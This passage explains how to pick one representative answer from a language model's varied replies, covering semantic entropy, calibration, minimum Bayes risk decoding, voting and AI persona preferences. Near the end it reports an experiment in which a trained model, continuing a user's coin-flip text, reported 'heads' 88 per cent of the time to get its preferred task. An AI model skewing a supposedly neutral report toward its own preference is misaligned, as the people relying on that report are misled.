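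Hoche and colleagues replaced the program that compares replies and reached a best average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method in their tests. The *Nature* study's 0.790 came from different models and questions, so the lower score is not evidence that detection has become harder. The improvement suggests that a tester with limited time should work on how replies are grouped before refining the entropy formula.

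### Predicting entropy without sampling

Drawing ten replies takes about ten times as much computation as drawing one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this extra computation by predicting the entropy from a model's hidden states, using a probe, which is a small classifier trained on these internal numbers. Their probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

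To train the probe, they recorded the hidden state at a chosen layer and token of the greedy reply to each question. They then drew ten replies at temperature 1, estimated the semantic entropy from the class counts, and labelled each question as high or low, using the threshold that minimized the variation within the two groups. The probe learned to predict this label from the hidden state. Training doesn't require correct answers, so a developer could use any suitable collection of questions.

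One version of the probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Its success suggests that the hidden state already contains information about how varied the model's answers will be. Another reads the state near the end of the reply. The researchers tested the probes on four sets of questions, using models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi-3 families. On kinds of questions not seen in training, the probes detected errors better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, but not as well as methods that sample many replies.

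Such a probe could help a developer working on a persona find the questions with unstable answers among thousands, then draw full samples only for those. The probe gives the probability that the entropy is high but doesn't show which meanings the answers are split between, while the predictor by Dong and colleagues estimates the probability of a particular meaning.

### What a low entropy leaves out

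Semantic entropy depends only on the class probabilities, so swapping the labels of two classes does not change it. If the season persona declined 48 per cent of the time and named autumn 28 per cent, its semantic entropy would still be 1.67 bits.

The entropy does not determine how far the most probable meaning leads the others. Four meanings with a probability of 0.25 each have an entropy of 2 bits, and all four are tied. A distribution with one meaning at 0.5 and four others at 0.125 each also has an entropy of 2 bits, but its leading meaning is four times as probable as any other. A report on a persona's answer should therefore give the shares of the leading meanings as well as the entropy.

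A low entropy also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in sampling. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a misconception, because training rewarded misleading answers, or because its reasoning fails in the same way each time.

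Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such repeated errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy reply is wrong and 15 further replies, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as the greedy one. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

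The researchers then tested how well several methods distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the reply | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's own hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
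| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The failure of semantic entropy follows largely from the definition. If all the sampled replies have the same meaning, the count-based entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so no correct answer can look more certain. The other methods do not depend on agreement between samples, so their results are more informative, and they too had more trouble with self-consistent errors.

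The second model helps because models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Comparing the modal meanings of two unrelated models is therefore a useful check on a factual answer. The low temperature in this study made a model's answers to the same question more likely to agree, so fewer errors would count as self-consistent at a temperature of 1.

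Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so each model could be compared with itself. Each answered 1,171 questions in mathematics, science and other subjects eight times in each mode. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random from the sample, would be identical. This probability was higher with reasoning in all ten pairings of a model with a question set. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339.

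Models also make fewer errors when they reason, so the two modes might have differed simply because they failed on different questions. When Althoubi compared only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers, the probability was still higher with reasoning in all nine usable comparisons. Many of the individual differences were statistically uncertain, so the evidence is that all nine were in the same direction. Majority voting did not become less useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which wrong answers could outvote the right one.

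He also tried giving replies with higher confidence scores more weight in the vote. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set did significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time. So even when uncertainty scores give some warning of errors, they may be of little use in choosing a different answer.

### When the share of the modal meaning matches its accuracy

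Nakkiran and colleagues investigated when the share of a model's replies that give a particular answer matches the probability that the answer is right. For example, an answer given in 70 per cent of replies would have a 70 per cent chance of being right. Their equivalence rule is a collapsing function, which takes a question and a reply and assigns the reply to one class. For mathematics problems it usually extracts the final number, and for other questions a language model reduces each reply to a short standard answer.

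The share of the modal meaning is the model's semantic confidence in that answer. A model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions with a given level of confidence, the fraction with a correct modal meaning equals that level. At 70 per cent confidence, for example, the modal meaning should be right on 70 per cent of the questions. Calibration concerns the average over a set of questions, so a calibrated model can still be much more reliable on some of the 70 per cent questions than on others.

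Ordinary training does not explicitly reward this kind of calibration, because a base model learns only to predict the next token of existing text. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why it arises anyway.

1. Suppose that the modal meaning has a share of 70 per cent on a group of questions but is right on only 60 per cent of them. Lowering the probability of every string in that class, until the class total is 60 per cent, would improve the model's predictions. The average loss, which is the surprise of the correct text, would fall by about 0.03 bits per question.
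2. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type can reduce its loss.
3. They assume that training a base model already makes every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier work supports this assumption without fully proving it.
4. The adjustment is easy if the model can predict how likely it is to end up with each meaning. To lower the probability of all answers that mean "Paris", it has to change the probabilities from the first token onwards, before the wording is settled.

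A base model should therefore be calibrated on questions for which it can predict its own distribution of answers in advance, even if it does not know which answer is correct. To test this prediction, the researchers trained small additions to models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters so that each model could predict its distribution of answers from a mathematics question alone. The models that learned this task best also tended to be better calibrated.

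Their main experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style of reply, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They prompted the models for a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning, and drew 50 replies to each question at temperature 1. The questions came from two mathematics sets and two factual ones.

| Type of model | Short or one-sentence answers | Step-by-step reasoning in mathematics |
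|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Poorly calibrated, with confidence too low |
| Instruction-tuned models | Often poorly calibrated, usually with confidence too high | Confidence too low on school problems, too high on harder ones |

Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones, even though they answered fewer questions correctly. Short phrases and full sentences also gave similar results, which supports the claim that calibration can apply to meanings regardless of wording.

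Most chat products use instruction-tuned models, which are base models trained further to follow requests. The theory applies only to training that rewards accurate probabilities. If training instead rewards each right answer, and one answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the model gets the most reward by always giving that answer. It then gives that answer 100 per cent of the time but is still right only 70 per cent of the time. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B fits this explanation. The base version and a version trained further on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, while a version also trained on preferences between pairs of replies was much less so.

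The fourth step of the explanation does not hold when a model reasons step by step, because the model often cannot predict the answer to a hard problem before working through it. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small plurality, because different attempts went wrong in different ways.

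### Reading a 70 per cent share

These results support reading a 70 per cent share as a 70 per cent chance of being right only when a base model answers directly at a temperature of 1 and the questions are similar to its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions, for example. Few chat products meet these conditions, because most use instruction-tuned models and many of those reason before they answer.

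Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was wrong on 48 per cent of the hard science questions where more than 80 per cent of its replies agreed. The figure is approximate because the replies came from students' separate runs, without a record of the exact model version. Ding also found that some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the options. Shuffling them lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29. A tester who asks a persona to choose from a list of seasons should therefore vary the order of the list.

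The share is also an estimate. If seven out of ten replies agree, the 95 per cent interval for the true share runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. If 35 out of 50 agree, it runs from about 57 to 83 per cent. The share also depends on the equivalence rule. A rule that accepts any date in the right year will usually give the modal meaning both a larger share and a better chance of being right than a rule that requires the exact day. A model can be calibrated under one rule and not under another.

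To use a meaning's share as the probability that it is right, a tester can check shares against similar questions with known answers. If the most common meaning has a share of about 70 per cent on each of 200 such questions and is right on 110 of them, a 70 per cent share corresponds to an accuracy of about 55 per cent for that model, prompt and equivalence rule.

The season question cannot be checked this way without an independent record of what the persona prefers. Without one, autumn's share of 0.48 is a prediction about behaviour, namely that the persona will name autumn in about 48 per cent of new conversations with the same prompt and settings.

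## Choosing the words that state the winning meaning

The count selects a meaning class, but a company that wants to print a persona's favourite season needs one string. Replies in the same class still differ in their hedges, reasons and tone, so a carelessly chosen reply can give the persona a hedge, reason or tone that is rare among its answers.

### Four ways to choose a representative reply

In the season example, autumn is the winning meaning, with a total probability of 0.48. Of that probability, "Autumn." has 33 per cent, "I'd say autumn." 27 per cent, "Autumn, for the colours." 23 per cent and "Probably fall." 17 per cent. If the company prints "Autumn, for the colours.", it includes a reason that is missing from 77 per cent of the persona's autumn replies.

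The most probable member is "Autumn.", which gives no reason, but this is partly luck. How widely probability is spread over wordings affects the choice within a class, just as it affects the choice between classes. Suppose the persona always worded its remark about the colours the same way, with probability 0.11, and spread the other 0.37 evenly over ten wordings without a reason, at 0.037 each. The remark about the colours would then be the most probable member.

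The most central member, or medoid, is the reply with the highest average similarity to the rest of its class. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, choose this reply because the average of several embeddings is a point in space with no text attached. But the medoid can contain details that most of the class omits. Suppose a class has seven replies that name autumn: two give the colours as a reason, two the cool air, two the harvest, and one gives all three. Let the similarity of two replies be the number of points they share, counting autumn as a point, divided by the number of different points they make between them. The reply with all three reasons has an average similarity of 0.50 to the others, and each of the others has 0.47. The medoid therefore gives three reasons, each of which is missing from four of the seven replies.

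A random member of the autumn class has a 23 per cent chance of mentioning the colours. If the company draws a new member for every user, the details appear in the right proportions, but if it wants one fixed reply, every user gets whatever details a single draw happened to include. *GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the earliest reply in the class, which is also an arbitrary choice, and reports that it performs as well as more careful choices. Its tests check whether a reply contains the right answer, so they would not reveal an unusual reason added to it.

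Someone can also write a new sentence, or have a language model summarize the class. A summary can leave out unusual details, but it can also combine details that never occurred together. For example, "Probably autumn, for the colours" has a hedge and a reason, but none of the listed replies has both. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) describes a more formal method that converts replies into a structured form and calculates the best response, even if the model never produced it. If the replies are the numbers 10, 12 and 20 and the penalty is the squared error, the best response is their average, 14. An average is reasonable for estimates of a distance, but it can't be calculated for seasons.

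Whichever method a tester uses, it helps to remove any hedge, reason or other detail in the proposed reply that most members of the class lack. In the season example, this leaves "Autumn." But 44 per cent of the autumn replies are hedged, and the bare word sounds more certain than those replies do. A tester who edits a reply should present the result as a summary, not a quotation.

### Deriving the choice from what counts as an error

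The best choice of reply depends on which mistakes matter. Decision theory expresses this with a utility function u(h, s), which is the credit for choosing reply h when s is the reply that the model would have given. The best choice has the highest expected utility:

expected utility of h = Σ P(s | x) × u(h, s), summed over all strings s

If only the exact string earns credit, as in the word-for-word guessing game described earlier, u is 1 when h and s are identical and 0 otherwise. The sum then reduces to P(h | x), so the best choice is the most probable string. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Eikema and Aziz, 2021) describes this result as well known.

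If only the meaning counts, u is 1 whenever h and s belong to the same class. The sum is then the total probability of the class that contains h, so the best choice is any answer with the most probable meaning. "Autumn." and "Autumn, for the colours." both have an expected utility of 0.48, so choosing between them requires a further criterion that considers more than the season. Within the class, exact matching would select the most probable member, while similarity would select a central one.

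If near misses earn partial credit, u can take any value from 0 to 1. Choosing the reply with the highest expected utility is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, where risk means expected loss and the loss is 1 − u. The term also covers the two stricter criteria, but researchers use it mostly with graded measures of similarity.

### When probability and similarity disagree

Suppose someone asks a persona to describe its ideal holiday. It describes a city break (A) with probability 0.40, a walk in the mountains (B) with probability 0.35, and a walk along the coast (B′) with probability 0.25. The two walks have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the city break.

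| Answer | Probability | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A: city break | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B: mountain walk | 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.55 |
| B′: coastal walk | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.53 |

If each row is a separate meaning, A is the modal meaning, but MBR decoding chooses B by 0.55 to 0.40. Both results are calculated correctly, and the better guess depends on what a coastal walk is worth to someone who wanted the mountains. A is better if the walk is worthless to them, and B is better if it would do almost as well.

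The similarity score, like the equivalence rule, determines whether A or B wins here. Treating the two walks as one meaning would give them 0.60, and treating them as unrelated would leave B at 0.35. B overtakes A once the similarity exceeds 0.2. A tester therefore has to justify the similarity scale as carefully as an equivalence rule.

In the earlier music example, jazz has a probability of 0.34, and the three kinds of classical music have 0.16 (baroque), 0.14 and 0.10. If these three have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and none to jazz or folk, baroque scores 0.352 and beats jazz. At a similarity of 0.7, it scores 0.328 and loses. In the first case, MBR decoding would present baroque as the persona's kind of music, although the persona names jazz more than twice as often as baroque. MBR decoding can choose the broader answer, "classical music", only if some reply uses those words or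 someone adds them as a candidate.

A program estimates a candidate's expected utility by averaging the candidate's similarity to a sample of replies. Eikema and Aziz (2021) show that this estimate is unbiased if the replies come from ordinary sampling, but not if they come from truncated sampling or beam search. The candidates can come from any source. Comparing 405 replies with one another takes 164,025 comparisons, but Eikema and Aziz got better translations with 100,500, by testing 1,005 candidates against 100 sampled replies. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the method's result and its best possible result shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

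### Evidence from machine translation

Researchers used MBR decoding for parsing and speech recognition in the 1990s and for translation soon afterwards. Interest revived when Eikema and Aziz (2020) measured how little probability the most likely translations had, in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (MAP decoding is the search for the modal string). They drew 1,000 translations of each test sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Between English and German, these translations covered 6.9 to 9.1 per cent of the total probability on average. Between English and Nepali or Sinhala, for which the systems had little training data, they covered 0.2 to 0.9 per cent.

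All 1,000 sampled translations were different for 41.5 to 87.3 per cent of the test sentences, depending on the language pair and direction. The sample included the beam search output for fewer than half of the English–German sentences, and for at most 8.4 per cent of those in the other pairs. The researchers concluded that the most probable translation was essentially arbitrary, although the samples as a whole resembled human translations in length and vocabulary.

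They then applied MBR decoding to 30 samples per sentence, using METEOR, a score for the overlap between two translations. The table gives the average METEOR scores on the test sentences.

| Method | English–German | Nepali and Sinhala |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Beam search | 37.1 | 24.3 |
| MBR decoding | 34.4 | 26.0 |

MBR decoding beat beam search only where the systems were least certain, and the comparison favored it because its translations were chosen and evaluated with the same score. These were small, specialized systems, so the percentages do not carry over to a chat model. Answers are much more concentrated when a question needs only one word, and in the season example a single string has a probability of 0.22. But for an answer of several paragraphs, a tester should not expect any string to occur twice.

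MBR decoding inherits the biases of its similarity measure. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found that some measures produced translations that were too short and others produced ones that were too long. German-to-French translations averaged between 18.0 and 20.9 tokens, depending on the measure, while human translations averaged 20.2. The method also overused common words, because a rare word seldom matches anything in the other samples. A persona's distinctive phrases would be at a similar disadvantage.

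The same preference for typical replies protects against strange ones. Müller and Sennrich added untranslated sentences to the training data, so that the systems sometimes copied the original instead of translating it. When about 10 per cent of the training examples were copies, beam search returned copies around half the time and MBR decoding did so less than 10 per cent of the time. A copy may be the most probable string, but it resembles few other samples.

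### Compromises that beat every distinct answer

MBR decoding can choose a reply because it partly resembles several incompatible answers. An earlier example had 40 replies naming autumn, 38 naming spring, 12 refusals and 10 replies of "I like the mild seasons best." Suppose the mild-seasons reply has a similarity of 0.5 to both autumn and spring, and all other pairs of different answers have a similarity of 0. The mild-seasons reply then scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.49, while autumn scores 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45. MBR decoding therefore chooses the vaguest answer, even though the persona gives it least often.

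*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives an example with a customer service model. A customer's router keeps losing its connection, and the prompt asks for either a list of repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Of six candidate replies, two are lists, three are emails and one mixes some steps with a line for the shop. MBR decoding chooses the mixture, which breaks the instruction.

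To test for this problem, the researchers built 3,000 sets of replies, each with a known mixture of types that differed in purpose (such as a question or an offer), emotion or format. They then checked whether the reply that MBR decoding chose from a whole set was also the best representative of its own type. It was in only 36.3 per cent of cases with one common similarity measure and 48.3 per cent with another. Because they built the sets with equal numbers of each type, these figures do not measure how often the problem occurs with a real model's replies.

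They tested three remedies. The first ignores any similarity below a threshold. In the mild-seasons example, a threshold of 0.6 would remove the compromise's partial credit, leaving it at 0.10 and autumn at 0.40. The second groups the replies and then takes the most central member of the largest group, which is essentially the procedure for finding a modal meaning. The third multiplies each similarity by a score for how closely the two replies match in type. All three increased how often the best representative of a type was chosen, to 98 per cent at best.

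The researchers also tried the remedies on ordinary requests, with 30 samples for each. Another language model judged the chosen replies against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how often the chosen reply won.

| Test | Ordinary MBR | Threshold | Grouping first | Matching by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, single turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
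| MT-Bench, several turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

Grouping the replies first gave small improvements in all three results. The one large gain came from the threshold. Eikema and colleagues also checked whether the gains were larger on requests whose replies varied more in type, and found no clear trend. Avoiding compromises may therefore not fully explain the improvements.

A compromise is sometimes the right answer. If a persona often replies that it cannot choose between autumn and spring, a reply that mentions both represents a real meaning class. But it is a mistake to infer this indecision when a persona names autumn in some conversations and spring in others.

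### What voting gains when answers can be marked

Most tests of voting over meanings use questions with known answers. The practice goes back to the majority votes in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Arzhantsev and colleagues point out that exact matching works well for short answers but splits the vote when two programs or proofs express the same solution differently.

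They also describe voting as the extreme case of sharpening the answer totals. Squaring the class totals in the season example and rescaling them gives autumn 0.66, declining 0.22 and spring 0.11. Higher powers move autumn's share towards 1 without changing the order. Sharpening whole replies before adding them up, however, puts declining ahead at power 3. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) uses separate powers for the reasoning and the answers. Only the power applied to the answers is sure to preserve their order, because the power applied to the reasoning favours some lines of reasoning and so changes the totals.

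Three methods from 2026 extend voting. In semantic cluster voting, Ahmed and Elafifi group ordinary samples by their embeddings. In GCoT-Decoding, Luo and colleagues explore different opening words and weight each resulting answer by its confidence. In *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) generate 32 replies in parallel from an approximately sharpened distribution and then vote. The table compares some of their results with a baseline, which is a single ordinary reply for cluster voting, the most confident path for GCoT-Decoding, and one weighted random draw from the 32 replies for power sampling.

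| Method, model and test | Replies | Baseline | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster voting, Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 (mathematics) | 32 | 59.0% | 67.5% |
| GCoT-Decoding, Gemma-7B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 or more | 15.3% | 21.8% |
| GCoT-Decoding, Gemma-7B, SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 10 or more | 41.9% | 54.6% |
| Power sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 32 | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Power sampling, Qwen3-4B, GPQA (hard science) | 32 | 29.8% | 34.3% |

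Ahmed and Elafifi tested three small chat models with up to 64 samples per prompt. On 50 mathematics problems, voting raised accuracy by 10 to 29 points. They compared a single reply with the best result from six sample sizes, which tends to overstate the gain, but the larger test in the table used a fixed sample size. On 120 open-ended prompts, such as requests for advice, voting added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, as scored by another language model. It made no measurable difference on questions needing longer factual answers.

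The open-ended replies varied little, so the vote had few alternatives to choose from. For the Qwen model, the largest group held a median of 97 per cent of the replies to a prompt, compared with 38 per cent for the same model before chat training. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the replies more varied but worse, and voting over them scored 0.64 points below a single reply at the usual temperature.

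Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their embeddings can group replies that share a template but differ in content. For a persona, this could put "My favourite season is autumn" and "My favourite season is spring" in one group, even though they give different answers. The grouping step also added almost nothing to their scores. Choosing the most central of all the replies did equally well on the open-ended prompts, and an ordinary vote did equally well on the mathematics problems.

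GCoT-Decoding begins with ten possible first tokens, chosen by rank (first, second, third, fifth, eighth and so on), and completes each one greedily. A rare opening therefore gets its own path, as a common one does. If the model's confidence drops sharply along a path, the method goes back and tries other continuations. Each answer's weight depends on the length of the reasoning and on the gap in probability between the top two tokens at each step of the answer. The class with the largest total weight wins, but it is not necessarily the most probable meaning, because the weights do not estimate how often the model gives each answer.

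Luo and colleagues' method did better than ordinary self-consistency with ten samples in most of their tests. On GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 41.7 per cent and self-consistency scored 28.5. On some mathematics tests it did worse than an earlier method for fixed answers, scoring 22.8 per cent against 43.8 on one set with Gemma-7B. On BARQA, which tests whether a model can work out from context what an expression refers back to, it scored 38.9 per cent with Qwen2.5-14B, below the greedy reply's 44.4. Having a language model combine the answers instead of grouping them by embeddings raised the SQuAD score from 54.6 to 55.8 per cent, but added about eight seconds per question.

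Ahmadi and colleagues compared voting with a weighted random draw from the same final replies, and voting did at least as well in 28 of 30 comparisons. They also changed the rule for keeping partial replies, to lose fewer unusual lines of reasoning. With both changes, accuracy rose to 81.4 per cent in the MATH-500 row of the table and 40.4 per cent in the GPQA row. But for Qwen3-4B, a single ordinary reply was more accurate than the complete method on two of the five tests, with 82.0 per cent against 81.8 on MATH-500 and 18.9 against 15.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems.

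Their vote counts identical final texts only once, because the sampling method makes copies of promising partial replies. This is sensible for long reasoning, where two independent samples rarely match word for word. For short replies, it would count distinct wordings instead of answers. A sample containing all eight listed season replies would give autumn four votes and the other two meanings two each, however often each string occurred. The rule would thus favor a meaning for being spread over many wordings, while comparing modal strings puts such a meaning at a disadvantage.

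### Accuracy and the model's own answer

The higher accuracy of voting does not show that the winning answer is the model's "real" answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 40 per cent of its replies and each of six wrong answers in 10 per cent. A vote over a large sample is then almost always right. If all the wrong replies gave the same answer instead, the vote would almost always be wrong. The vote finds the model's most frequent answer in both cases, and its accuracy differs only because of whether the errors agree.

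A method can also improve accuracy without finding the most frequent answer. The confidence weights in GCoT-Decoding and the sharpened reasoning in power sampling both change how much each reply counts. In the extreme case, a method could look up the correct answer and return it whenever it appeared in the sample. This would score at least as well as any vote over the same replies, but it would not show which answer the model usually gives.

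Even in mathematics, "the model's answer" can mean an answer the model is able to produce or the one it produces most often. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, Ahmadi and colleagues found a correct answer among the 32 final replies for 84.8 per cent of the problems, but their vote returned a correct answer for only 81.8 per cent. In the 3 per cent of problems that make up the difference, the model produced the right answer at least once, but the vote selected a wrong one.

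In arithmetic, voting plausibly removes random slips and reveals the underlying answer, because a mistake in one step can produce any of many wrong results, while correct work always leads to the same one. This explanation is harder to apply to a question of taste. In the season example, 52 per cent of the replies do not name autumn, and no worked solution would identify them as slips. Even if the share of the vote reliably predicted accuracy on mathematics problems, that would not show that these replies were slips.

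## Which single answer can stand for an AI persona

Unlike arithmetic questions, questions about a persona's tastes or values usually have no answer key, so anyone who wants one canonical answer has to decide what it should match.

People's behaviour provides a partial check on their stated preferences, and researchers have tried something similar with personas. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, a user promises to flip a coin and assign a task that the model had preferred in earlier tests (working out a dice probability) if it lands heads, or one that it had avoided (planning to poison a city's water supply) if it lands tails. The text breaks off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 variants, the base model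 usually gave the two outcomes about the same probability. The trained model was completing the user's words, not the persona's, so the result is evidence of a preference that is partly independent of what the persona says.

Such a check is harder to design for a favourite season. A tester could ask the persona for 100 short poems about any season and count how many are about autumn, its stated favourite. But a high count might not confirm the preference, because autumn may simply be a popular subject for poems.

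### Three candidates

The greedy reply is the easiest to reproduce. Anyone with the same model, prompt and software should get the same text from a single call, without sampling several replies or needing a rule for which ones are equivalent. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, defend greedy settings in a study of how 24 language models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They argue that the rankings are very stable across identical runs and therefore reflect "genuine model propensities" rather than random noise.

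The main objection to greedy decoding is that it gives the same answer on every run, however weak the model's preference is. If a model chooses privacy over truthfulness with a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding chooses privacy every time, just as it would at 0.99. A propensity is normally how likely something is to happen, and the greedy reply doesn't show this. For longer replies, the greedy answer also depends on which replies share their opening words, as the season example showed. Mahajan and colleagues reduce the problem of weak preferences by comparing every pair of values in both orders and in five wordings, for a total of 1,200 greedy replies per model. A weak preference is likely to flip between wordings, so their rankings are better evidence than one greedy reply to one question.

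The most probable meaning does not depend on how each reply happens to be worded, and its share of the replies indicates how often the next user will receive that answer. But it may account for fewer than half the replies, and it can change with the rule for deciding which replies mean the same thing. Nor does the frequency of an answer settle what a character is like. For example, a shy character might decline to name a favourite season nine times out of ten and still have one.

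The developer's description defines an AI persona as a novelist's description defines a character. If a novelist writes that her detective was born in Leeds, he was born there, however often he says otherwise. Marks and colleagues similarly think that the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude partly constitutes the character. They also cite evidence that training a model on a description can help make the description true. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of this.

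But descriptions leave most details open. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) explains how the company trained traits such as curiosity into Claude 3. Staff wrote a list of traits. For each trait, the model generated relevant messages, wrote several replies to each message and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the character. Anthropic then used the rankings for further training. It preferred broad traits to narrow opinions where possible and did not want Claude to treat the traits as strict rules, so the list does not determine details such as a favourite season. Anthropic also wanted the model to be honest about whatever views it leaned towards after training, which implies looking to the model's replies for anything the description omits.

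A model's behaviour may also fail to match a description in its prompt. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its system prompt, with instructions to follow it strictly, and then gave the model moral dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less closely, and consistently did so for the Claude models. A company that adds "favourite season: spring" to a prompt therefore still has to sample replies to find out whether the persona now names spring. A system prompt has a weaker effect than training, so developers may still be able to shape a persona through training.

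### One word from each of 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how models choose when many answers are acceptable. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times, in separate conversations with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1. A few models became unavailable before he added the later prompts, which left about 78,000 usable answers.

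In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80 per cent of replies. The most common desert was the Sahara, at 99 per cent, and the most common tree was oak, at 95 per cent. In the median category, the leading answer had 58 per cent. The most common virtue, honesty, had 23 per cent. When the prompt was only to pick a word, 46 per cent of replies were "serendipity".

The results from these prompts show how models choose among equally valid answers, not what they like. Someone who prefers willows might still say "oak" when asked to name any tree, and the same could be true of a model. The results are relevant to a persona's favourites only if models have the same habits when asked for a favourite.

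Parikh scored each model by how unusual its answers were. The score is the average surprise of the answers, in bits, based on how often all the other models gave the same answers. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

He then repeated the prompts at a requested temperature of 0, which should produce the greedy reply. The table shows scores for some of the models whose answers changed most, with Claude Opus 4.5 for comparison.

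| Model | Score at temperature 1 | Score at requested temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 3.32 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 3.68 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 2.03 |
| WizardLM-2 | 3.04 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

WizardLM-2 was among the five models with the most unusual answers at temperature 1, but it was the most conventional of all at temperature 0. A description based on its temperature 0 answers would be reproducible, but would give a poor idea of what people read at ordinary settings.

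The small change for Claude Opus 4.5 has a different explanation. Only 58 of the 105 services appeared to apply the requested temperature of 0. The other 47, including those for every Claude model and for every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards, produced as much variety as before, so their second run only repeats the first and gives no information about greedy replies. Parikh counted a service as applying the temperature if the variety of its answers fell by a set amount. This test may have missed some services that did apply it, because a model that almost always repeats itself has little variety to begin with. Even so, a tester who requests temperature 0 from a commercial service should send the same prompt several times before calling the result a greedy reply.

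Parikh also scored each model by its most frequent answer in each category, which comes close to scoring its modal meaning. WizardLM-2 scored 1.95 by this measure, between its sampled and greedy scores. With only one word per reply, the greedy reply should usually match the true modal meaning. Much of the difference between the 1.95 and the greedy score probably comes from the small sample, because the most frequent of eight widely scattered answers is often not the most probable one.

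### Agreement between models and stability within one

If half of the pooled replies name the same flower, every model might name it half the time, or half of the models might always name it and the others never. Each model has a stable answer only in the second case. To tell these cases apart, Parikh also counted how many different answers each model gave to the same prompt. The table shows his figures converted to averages for eight replies.

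| Model | Different answers in eight replies | Replies that differ from the most common answer overall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2 | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.5 | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.6 | 41% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.6 | 55% |
| Phi-4 | 5.0 | 73% |

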